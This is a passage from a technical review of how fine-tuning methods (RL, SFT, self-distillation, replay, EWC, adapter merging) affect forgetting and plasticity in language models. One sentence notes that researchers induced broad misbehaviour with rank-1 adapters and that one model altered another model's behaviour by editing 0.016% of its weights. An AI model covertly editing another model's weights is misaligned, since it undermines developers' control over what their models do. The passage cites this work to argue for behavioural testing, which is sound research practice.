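Rounding also affects how researchers should count changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues object to the fixed cut-off of 0.00001 in *The Path Not Taken* (2025). Near 0.0005, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0000038 apart, so a weight can move by two such steps and still count as unchanged. With a cut-off that scales with the size of the weight, they found that RL had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights in the models they examined.

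The share of weights counted as unchanged in the same model depends heavily on the cut-off. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, Zhu and colleagues report that RL left 53.8% of the weights unchanged. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, used the fixed cut-off and report 77.4%. They also list an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and an RL model with only 46.5%, so the share of changed weights does not reliably show which kind of training a model has had.

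When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in 32 bits had the same effect but did not improve performance. These results, together with the dense gradients that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, are strong evidence that most "unchanged" weights do receive updates.

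Rounding alone can't explain where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models that different developers had trained from the same starting model with different data. The sets of changed weights had an overlap of about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random sets. They argue that the pretrained model's structure steers RL away from the strongest directions in each matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation may also be partly right, because updates on familiar text could be smaller and therefore more likely to be lost to rounding. Their comparisons include public models trained with different settings, so the effect of the data is hard to isolate.

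### Sparse updates and rank-1 adapters

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that RL's changes to each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This need not conflict with the success of rank-1 adapters, because the number of changed entries and the rank of the change are different properties. Changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries, yet the change can have the full rank of 4,096, while adding 1 to every entry is a rank-1 change.

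Rounding can even turn a low-rank change into a high-rank one. Take a rank-1 change with these entries:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

If rounding removes every entry below 3, the rows become (9, 6, 3), (6, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 0). No row is now a mixture of the other two, so the change has rank 3, the maximum for a matrix of this size. Rank also counts a very weak direction the same as a strong one. Most of the effect of a full-rank update could therefore come from a few directions, and we can't tell from Mukherjee and colleagues' rank figures whether it does.

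The larger reason is that many different sets of weights solve the same task, as in the example with 1,000 weights. Full fine-tuning ends at one of these solutions, and nothing in the process favours a low-rank one. A rank-1 adapter can reach only low-rank solutions, but some of those worked as well as full fine-tuning on the mathematics problems that Thinking Machines Lab tested.

TinyLoRA is a more extreme case because it works through the strongest directions of each weight matrix, which RL tends to change little when all the weights are trainable. Zhu and colleagues found that restricting RL to the weights most closely tied to those directions gave worse results. PiSSA, a form of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions, had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often became unstable at higher learning rates. TinyLoRA's results suggest that training through these directions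 can still work for some models and tasks, even if it is not the best method.

### Counting weights is a poor measure of change

Training adjusted thirteen parameters, but merging them into the model can change billions of its weights, because each parameter scales a change to entire matrices. A developer who reports a small update should say whether the figure is for trained parameters or changed weights.

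Neither count reflects how far each weight moved or how much the output depends on it. The Fisher approximation used to choose which weights to unfreeze includes both. By that formula, a million weights with a score of 0.04 that each move by 0.0001 add about 0.0002 in total to the KL divergence between the old and new models. One weight with a score of 4 that moves by 0.1 adds about 0.02, a hundred times as much.

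The number of weights changed also cannot be used to predict whether two updates will work together. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of two RL models trained on mathematics from the same starting point, and the merged model scored below the average of the two. Merging two SFT models, whose updates changed a much larger share of the weights, produced a score above their average. The two RL updates were nearly at right angles to each other, even though runs from the same starting model tend to change many of the same weights. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) affect the same two weights but are at right angles.

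Harmful changes can be as small as useful ones. Researchers have produced broad misbehaviour with rank-1 adapters, and in another experiment one model altered a second model's behaviour by editing 0.016% of the second model's weights. To find out how much an update has changed a model's behaviour, a developer has to compare the old and new versions' outputs, including on requests unrelated to the training data.

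## Choosing training data and objectives that limit forgetting

Two updates can reach the same score on a new task but cause different amounts of forgetting. Most tasks have many acceptable answers, and training a model to favour those it already gives changes it less than teaching it ones it almost never gives. Which of these happens depends on the training examples and the loss, regardless of which weights the developer has unfrozen.

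### Several ways to be correct

Suppose a request has two correct answers, A and B. Before training, the model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. Each of the three updates below makes it correct every time:

| Model | A | B | Wrong | KL from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Correct answers rescaled | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 |
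| A alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.92 |
| B alone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

For the rescaled model, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. For B alone, it is 1 × log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

The table uses KL(tuned ‖ base), the same direction as the usual penalty in RL. In the other direction, KL(base ‖ tuned), all three updated models are infinitely far from the base, because they never produce the wrong answers that the base gave half the time. Real models don't give these answers a probability of exactly zero. If the rescaled model and the B model both kept a 1% chance of a wrong answer, and the B model also kept a 1% chance of A, rescaling would still be closer to the base, with a KL(base ‖ tuned) of 1.61 compared with 3.20 for B.

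An idealised form of RL produces the rescaled model. The model samples its own answers, and only the correct ones earn a reward. Because it gives A four times as often as B, 80% of the rewarded answers are A, and training moves the model towards that mixture. SFT trains the model to copy the demonstrations. The model learns only B if the demonstrations all use B, but stays fairly close to the base model if they all use A.

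### RL's Razor

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposed that this difference explains why RL forgets less than SFT. It proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL converges to whichever correct solution has the smallest KL(tuned ‖ base). Neural networks do not generally satisfy those assumptions, so the explanation also needs experimental support.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model to pick up a can. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and retention of old abilities. They measured old abilities with six general language tests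 and, for the robot model, with the task of opening and closing drawers.

As the new score rose, the old scores stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains in the new score came with large losses in the old ones. SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, so using a larger model did not avoid it.

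To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that classifies handwritten digits and clothes. They then trained it only to say whether a digit is odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. One SFT version labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1, while RL accepted any correct label. They compared possible predictors of how much the network forgot about clothes, using R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains:

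| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned ‖ base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The best predictor is therefore KL(base ‖ tuned), although the proof concerns the other direction. In the language models, its R² was 0.71.

In a control experiment, the researchers tested whether SFT itself causes the extra forgetting. They calculated the ideal labels for the digit task, which make every answer correct while staying as close as possible to the base model's probabilities. A model trained with SFT on these labels forgot less than one trained with RL. Nobody can calculate such labels for a language model, because that would require listing every acceptable answer. As a more practical check, the researchers used SFT to train a model on answers from an RL-trained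 model, and the new model matched RL's trade-off.

They also compared four methods on the chemistry questions. SFT on correct answers sampled from the current model throughout training behaved like GRPO. SimPO, which trains on good and bad answers from other models, behaved like ordinary SFT. The results therefore depended on whether the model had written the training text itself, and including bad answers made little difference.

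### Retaining by Doing

In *Retaining by Doing*, which first appeared a month later, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also find that RL forgets less, but they doubt that KL explains it. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table shows the percentage points gained on the new task and the average lost on other tasks, including two safety tests.

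| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means the other scores rose slightly. SFT learned more than RL only on instructions and, by one point, on knowledge with Qwen.

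Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the RL method to see which protects old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, usually reduced the gains but caused little extra forgetting. They concluded that on-policy data protects old abilities.

How recent that data is also matters. Training on correct answers that the model wrote before training began, which the researchers call Self-SFT, still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and again keeping only the correct ones, caused mild or no forgetting and scored about the same as ordinary SFT. This takes much less compute than generating answers at every step.

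The simple theory doesn't easily explain why Self-SFT failed. In the example above, 80% of the base model's correct answers are A and 20% are B, so training on them should produce the rescaled model. But Self-SFT used at most five answers per request and made two passes through them. A likely explanation is that the model learned those particular texts too strongly, instead of the whole range of correct answers they came from.

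A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that RL's advantage is limited. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. If the model already had a second curve that RL could move towards the new task, RL left the curve for old knowledge nearly intact. But as they placed the new task further away, RL began to cause forgetting too. A model with only one curve forgot slightly more with RL than with SFT.

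### How well KL predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues also measured KL(base ‖ tuned) on 100 examples per task and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting. That corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit, compared with 0.71 for the curve in *RL's Razor*. The gap is partly due to how the two groups pooled their data. A typical divergence after SFT was around 900 on Countdown but under 50 on general knowledge, so a correlation across all tasks mixes very different scales.

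Comparisons within a task avoid this problem, but they only partly support KL as a predictor of forgetting. In all six cases that Chen and colleagues list for their two smallest models, RL had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But the SFT method with the higher KL forgot more than the other SFT method in only two of the six cases. When the small Llama model learned general knowledge, for example, Self-SFT had a KL of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while ordinary SFT had a KL of 48 and lost 28.9.

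Other results on the link between KL and forgetting are just as mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that higher KL went with more forgetting on one collection of documents but often with less on another, though each comparison used only six models. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL rose as old abilities declined when training used evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights. When training used GRPO, scores on old abilities stayed stable and had no relation to KL.

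*CRAFT* (2026) reports that updates with a higher KL caused less forgetting in a series of 15 tasks. This apparent contradiction comes from the method's design, which gives such updates less weight when merging them with earlier ones, so the most extreme updates changed the final model least.

KL on the new task is useful because a developer can measure it during training without any data from old tasks. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities. Those abilities therefore still need testing when KL is low, and a rising KL is a reason to test them sooner.

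### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a reward, and many companies have only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, designed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for this situation. It relies on the fact that a model usually does better on a request when its prompt contains a worked example. SDFT trains the model to do as well without the example. (An unrelated method from 2024 has the same name, as *iSDFT* (2026) points out. It rewrites the dataset once and then uses ordinary SFT.)

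For each request and its demonstration, training goes as follows:

1. The student, which is the model being trained, receives only the request and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the request, the demonstration and an instruction to give an answer of its own.
3. The teacher does not write anything. It computes its probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's answer.
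4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.
5. The teacher's weights move a small way towards the student's, so the teacher improves too.

For example, the student might start to call the wrong software tool. The teacher has the correct call in its prompt, so it gives the right tool's name a higher probability, and training raises that probability in the student. The text is on-policy because the student wrote it, and the method needs no reward.

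The derivation uses KL(student ‖ teacher) as the loss, but KL(teacher ‖ student) worked better in practice. To check that the teacher was a suitable target, Shenfeld and colleagues tested it on tool use. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 solved 42% of the tasks without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. They also measured KL(tuned ‖ base), which was 1.26 for a model after SFT and 0.68 for the teacher. The trained student's value may be lower or higher than the teacher's.

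In the main experiment, a model trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. With SFT, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. With SDFT, the model learned all three skills while keeping the earlier ones and its general abilities. In separate runs that each taught one skill, SDFT was the only one of four methods that improved the new skill without significantly harming general abilities.

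The source of the text again mattered. The student improved less when the researchers trained it on answers the teacher wrote than when they used SDFT.

SDFT needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and took four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-weight model, which could not make enough use of the demonstrations, but scored four points higher at 7 billion weights and seven points higher at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" that made sense only for the teacher. SDFT also worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it did not already do so.

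### SFT with gentler settings

SFT's poor results depend partly on how researchers choose the learning rate and batch size. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the tool-use experiment and found an SFT run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch that scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on old abilities. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one question.

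They also reran the worst case in the table above, in which Llama 8B gained 11.1 points on general knowledge and lost 38.5 on other tasks. A different SFT setting matched RL's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had reported that Self-SFT with a lower learning rate could not reach the same score, so whether gentler settings work may depend on the model, the data and how wide a range of settings the developer tries.

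In a third test, a model learned chemistry and then tool use. Changing only the settings for the second stage let SFT preserve the model's chemistry ability about as well as SDFT did.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is not what makes learning without forgetting possible. Their results do show that it isn't always necessary. They also found that SDFT works across a wider range of settings than SFT, although badly chosen settings can make SDFT forget a lot too. On-policy data may therefore mainly make forgetting easier to avoid. Their criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compares the best trade-offs from many runs. But none of its SFT runs on language models used a learning rate below 0.00001, so it may also have missed gentler settings.

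Joshi and colleagues suggest two rules for choosing a checkpoint. The first adds the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on old ones:

total = change in new-task score + change in old-task score

By this rule, the gentler tool-use run is better by 8.24 points. The second rule limits how far old abilities may fall, for example to one point, and picks the run with the best new-task score within that limit. A small set of old-task questions is enough to apply either rule, which reduces the evaluation needed for the search.

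### Failures on reasoning models

In July 2026, two papers reported that self-distillation can harm a model. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method closely related to SDFT on five models that write long reasoning before they answer. The teacher received the full solution to each mathematics problem. All five models did worse on competition mathematics after training. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, dropped from a score of 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, while a 7-billion-weight OLMo model dropped only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

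Further tests on the smallest model separated the effect of the teacher from the effect of the solution:

| Teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% |
| Larger model, without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model, with the solution | 35.0% |
| The model's own copy, with the solution | 30.8% |

Giving the teacher the solution therefore caused the harm. On-policy training with the larger teacher helped as long as that teacher received only the problem.

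Kaur and colleagues think the solution makes the teacher too certain. A model that has to find the answer benefits from stopping to check its work, often with words such as "wait" or "maybe". A teacher with the solution in its prompt gives those words a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to write them. In one attempt that ended correctly, the teacher gave the word "but" a probability roughly 300,000 times lower than the student did. After training with the larger teacher and the solution, the small model wrote "wait" about 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. The researchers do not claim to have proved that this caused the lower scores.

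The damage appeared mainly when the models had an output limit of 32,000 tokens or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained models did as well as before or better. This may explain why Shenfeld and colleagues got a seemingly contradictory result. They used SDFT to train an OLMo reasoning model on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT lowered it to 23.5%. The model's answers in that experiment averaged only about 4,600 tokens before training.

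Two changes reduced the harm. Showing the teacher only the final answer kept scores on long problems closer to the original. Training a 4-billion-weight model with reasoning switched off left its average score almost unchanged when it was tested with reasoning on. Kaur and colleagues did not test how well the models kept other skills, so their results concern only damage to the skill being trained.

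*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, another relative of SDFT, whose teacher receives feedback on the student's attempts. The models learned mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO had the higher mathematics score at first, 56.4% against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the series, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, barely above the 32.7% before training, and it scored only 9.9% on tool use. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

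A teacher that changed quickly made SDPO much less stable. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed during the third task. In a separate test on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that a fast-changing teacher picks up the student's errors and then trains the student on them. Both methods used on-policy data, so on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting.

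### Choosing a method

If a program or a person can reliably score answers, RL on the model's own attempts is the method with the best evidence for preserving old abilities. A company that finds RL too expensive can have the model generate answers at the start of each pass, discard the wrong ones and use SFT on the rest. Both methods need a model that already succeeds sometimes. If it never does, the company needs to train it on demonstrations first.

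If the developer has only demonstrations, SFT is the starting point that takes the least compute. The developer should try several low learning rates and small batches, then choose a checkpoint based on scores on both new and old tasks. Training an adapter or mixing in earlier examples may reduce forgetting further. *InfoSFT* (2026) offers another option, a version of SFT that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns neither very high nor very low probability.

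SDFT is worth the extra computation if SFT still causes too much forgetting and the model has at least about 7 billion weights. It also suits reasoning models when the demonstrations contain only short answers, because SFT on those answers can teach the model to stop reasoning. The developer should then test the model on hard problems at its full output length, since tests with a lower limit could miss the damage that Kaur and colleagues found.

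With only documents, the first step is to turn them into questions and answers. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the model to know about. The indirect questions below require the new facts without asking for them outright:

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 7% |
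| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article supplied in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

The SDFT teacher received both the article and the answer to each question. When it received only the article, the student got all details right on 75% of questions, so well-written answers are worth the effort. The last row assumes a search that always finds the right article, but a real search will sometimes miss it. Even so, a company that needs exact details should keep the documents available for retrieval after training the model on them.

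## Making many updates in sequence

When a developer updates a model repeatedly, each round of training starts from weights that earlier rounds changed. A loss of half a point on older tasks is easy to miss after one update, but twenty such losses add up to ten points.

### Measuring a sequence of updates

To follow these losses, researchers test the model on every task so far after each round of training. This example has three tasks:

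| Test | After training on task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| Task 2 | – | 82 | 79 |
| Task 3 | – | – | 85 |

*Towards General Industrial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of large models in industry, defines average accuracy as the mean score on all tasks at the end of training. Here it is (70 + 79 + 85) / 3 = 78.

Backward transfer is the average change in the score on each earlier task since the model learned it:

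backward transfer = Σᵢ [ R(T, i) − R(i, i) ] / (T − 1)

T is the number of tasks, R(t, i) is the score on task i after training on task t, and the sum runs over every task except the last. In the example, the score on task 1 fell by 10 points and the score on task 2 by 3, so backward transfer is −6.5. A positive value would mean later training improved performance on the earlier tasks.

Backward transfer is useful only alongside accuracy, because a model that learns nothing has nothing to forget. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compared systems that look for defects in products. One method had positive backward transfer, meaning it got better at earlier tasks as training went on, but its accuracy was close to chance.

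Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. One updated planner in *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, lost 9 test cases and gained 8, so its overall score fell by only 0.018. Backward transfer misses damage done before or during training on a task. If the released model scored 88 on task 2 and the first two rounds of training lowered this to 82, backward transfer would include only the later fall to 79. A developer should therefore add a column for the original model's scores.

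Short sequences may not separate good methods from bad ones. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compared 90 combinations of methods and found little difference between them in pilot runs of five tasks. The full search started with ten tasks, then extended the best ten combinations to 100 tasks.

### Replay

Replay keeps some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into each new round of training. A small gradient step on new data changes the loss on old data by approximately:

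change in old loss ≈ −learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

A training step on a new task also helps the old task if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions, but harms it if they point in opposing directions. Replay reduces this harm by adding the old task's gradient to the update. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) analyses replay this way. In its experiments, replay greatly reduced forgetting when successive datasets conflicted, but made little difference when the data only drifted slowly.

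The developer has to store the examples. A store of 10,000 holds 1,000 for each of ten tasks, but only 100 for each of a hundred. A larger store takes longer to train on. Red Hat, a business software company, points out in *Sculpting subspaces* (2025) that privacy rules and licences can forbid a company to keep old data at all. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model usually doesn't have the original training data, so it has to use similar public text instead. The store can also hold examples of safe refusals.

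### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples during later training. It adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to an earlier task:

loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) Σⱼ F(j) · [ θ(j) − θ*(j) ]²

θ*(j) is the value of weight j after the old task, F(j) is its Fisher score on that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is λ times the Fisher approximation of the KL divergence between the old and new models, so it estimates how much the old task's outputs have changed.

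EWC solves the spam filter's problem. The filter's output on strangers' messages depends on *a* but not on *b*, so the exact Fisher score is 1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. When the owner trains on colleagues' messages, the loss is ½(*a* + *b*)² + (λ/2)(*a* − 1)². This loss is zero at *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the same values that freezing *a* or using replay would produce.

The developer must store an old value and a Fisher score for every weight, which takes 28 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits per number. Storage grows with each task if the developer keeps a separate penalty for each one, but not if they add the scores into a running total. The approximation is accurate only near the old weights, so it becomes less reliable as updates move the weights further from where the developer measured the scores. More weights also acquire high scores with each task, which leaves fewer free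 to change when the model learns something new.

### Updates in unused directions

A weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. If an update ΔW maps every input from earlier tasks to zero, the matrix's outputs on those tasks stay the same. For example, if the second number in every old input is zero, training can change the second column of W without affecting the old tasks.

The number of such directions is limited. A matrix with 4,096 columns has 4,096 independent input directions, so if each task used 100 new ones, the 41st task would not have enough left. Similar tasks share directions, but ordinary text also slightly uses a great many of them, so a method needs a rule for which are important enough to protect.

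O-LoRA gives each task a LoRA adapter and keeps it at right angles to the adapters for earlier tasks, which the developer has to store. Red Hat's method instead estimates the important directions from the current weights. Before each task, it applies singular value decomposition to every matrix and protects the strongest directions. It then removes part of the gradient G:

G′ = G − U Uᵀ G V Vᵀ

U contains the protected output directions and V the protected input directions. The method stores nothing from earlier tasks. Red Hat claims that the method guarantees old knowledge stays intact, but the formula blocks only changes that link a protected input direction to a protected output direction, so the output for an old input can still change in an unprotected direction. A direction that is weak in the matrix may still be important for some task.

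Red Hat compared the methods on sequences of text-classification tasks, using the older language model T5-large:

| Method | Accuracy, 5 tasks | Accuracy, 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| EWC | 48.7% | 45.1% |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Red Hat's method | 75.9% | 71.3% |

The longer sequence includes different tests, so forgetting may not explain the whole drop between the columns. Red Hat claims in its title to have "solved" continual learning, but its method beats O-LoRA by 0.1 points on five tasks and 1.7 on fifteen. Classification results are also weak evidence about performance on long answers or reasoning.

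### Separate adapters and merged models

Giving each task its own adapter also prevents interference, but a router, usually a small classifier, must then select the right adapter for each request. The developer stores the router and every adapter.

The router can now cause errors too. Suppose the right adapter answers 90% of requests correctly and a wrong one answers 60%. If the router chooses correctly 95% of the time, overall accuracy is 88.5%. If adding similar tasks lowers the router's accuracy to 80%, overall accuracy falls to 84%. The developer must also retrain the router whenever a task arrives, which can make it forget earlier tasks. Separate adapters don't learn from one another, and a request that combines two tasks may need both adapters.

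Merging removes the router by combining separately trained updates into one model:

merged weights = base weights + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K

Δᵢ is the update for task i, and wᵢ is its share. The developer stores the base and the updates, though some methods keep only a running merged model. Averaging 14 updates equally shrinks each to a fourteenth of its original size. Larger shares preserve more of each update but let the updates interfere more with each other.

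### Geometry Conflict

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, looked for a measurement that shows when updates will interfere. For each layer, they calculate a matrix C = ΔᵀΔ, which records the input directions that the update Δ acts on and how strongly. After expressing two such matrices in shared directions, as A and B, they calculate:

conflict = [ tr(A) + tr(B) − 2 tr( (A^½ B A^½)^½ ) ] / [ tr(A) + tr(B) ]

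Here, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If A has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, B has 1 and 4, and all other entries are zero, the conflict is (5 + 5 − 2 × 4) / 10 = 0.2. The conflict ranges from 0 for identical matrices to 1 for updates that act on entirely different directions.

The measure gives updates in different directions the highest conflict, which seems odd because the orthogonal methods treat them as the safest. It also ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have a conflict of 0 even though one undoes the other. These properties may help explain why conflict between pairs of updates predicted forgetting poorly.

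Forgetting correlated more strongly with the mismatch between task updates and the model's accumulated state than with conflict between pairs of updates. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights by four methods and measured how far each old task fell from its best earlier score. The rank correlation with forgetting was 0.30 for conflict between pairs, 0.48 for the size of the update and 0.59 for the mismatch with the model's state. The correlation for mismatch rose from 0.16 on the smallest model to 0.86 on the largest. It was strongest under plain sequential SFT and weaker under replay or merging, where there was less variation in forgetting to explain. Both the mismatch and the forgetting tend to grow during a sequence, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

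The researchers then built a merging method, GCWM, that rescales the updates to a common geometry and relies more on this correction in layers with high conflict. They trained on 14 subjects, from law to physics, with 1,000 examples of each:

| Method | Average score, 8B model | Average score, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential SFT | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| EWC | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Replay (FOREVER) | 59.6% | 66.5% |
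| Merging (GCWM) | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Joint training on all subjects | 65.3% | 68.6% |

GCWM did well, but its conflict measurement may contribute little. On the smallest model, the full method scored 27.1%, and removing the part that adjusts the correction to the conflict lowered the score by at most 0.4 points.

In another experiment, the models learned mathematics and then programming. According to the paper's text, GCWM averaged 62.6% on the 1.7-billion-weight model, almost 6 points above the next-best merging method. But the six scores in the paper's table average 58.3%, which would put GCWM only 1.5 points ahead of that method and tie it with the replay method.

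### Loss of plasticity

Even if a method prevents forgetting, a network can gradually lose the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed it in networks that learned long series of changing image tasks. In their handwritten-digit experiments, smaller networks lost plasticity sooner. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, periodically resets units that have become mostly inactive.

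Backward transfer cannot detect this problem because it only measures how the score on each task changes after the model has trained on that task. Comparing the scores the model first reached on each task doesn't help much either, since later tasks may be harder. A better test is to train a copy of the model on the same unfamiliar task after every few updates, record how quickly it learns, and discard the copy.

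Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used this test on language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting the embedding layer. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. Learning the other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, but every model eventually learned it less efficiently. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for the 83-million-weight model. The researchers reset the optimizer before each task, so its stored averages could not be the cause.

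They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the number of training tokens before the decline starts by about 1.8. The formula predicts that the decline will start after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this fits an earlier study by Springer and colleagues, in which 1-billion-weight models were harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, while 7-billion-weight models showed no consistent problem at 2 trillion.

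Models with 5 to 27 million weights also lost plasticity without abrupt changes of language, when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, though the 27-million-weight model took longer to fall back to its initial learning efficiency (475 billion tokens against 320 billion). The researchers could not identify a single cause. In one model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the model with the worst decline showed no such increase in inactive units in its later cycles.

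Researchers have good evidence of plasticity loss in small language models, but not yet in the large models that companies update after release. The prediction for 7 billion weights extends the formula to a model 22 times larger than any the researchers trained. A company that trains on 10 million tokens a week would need almost ten years to finish one 5-billion-token block. Pretraining may be the greater concern, since some released models have already trained on more than 9 trillion tokens. Token counts are only a rough guide, though, because fine-tuning uses different data and learning rates.

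### Evidence from factories

Factories have dealt with changing data for years, and their records provide longer real sequences than most language-model experiments. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) reports work with the engineering company Bosch on predicting when machines will need maintenance. Manufacturers often cannot keep all their old data because of its volume, data-governance rules or system limits.

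A method called ReCL reconstructs old training examples from the model's own weights. Gradient training tends to push a classifier towards the boundary with the widest gap between classes. The examples nearest that boundary largely determine the final weights, so ReCL can search for inputs that would have produced those weights. It then mixes the reconstructed examples with the new data. ReCL can also work alongside other continual-learning methods.

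Janetzky and colleagues report large gains on public image datasets, on data from a high-volume precision-machining process at Bosch, and on streaming data from its machines. This is evidence that continual learning can help with real industrial data, but they did not test language models. ReCL also raises a privacy concern, because if old examples can be reconstructed from the weights, deleting the original files does not fully remove the information.

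A company can test an update method on historical records by training on each month's data and testing on the next month's. This shows how the method would have handled real changes and lets the company compare several methods on the same data. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for factory inspection, also varies the order of the tasks, since a method's performance may depend on the order.

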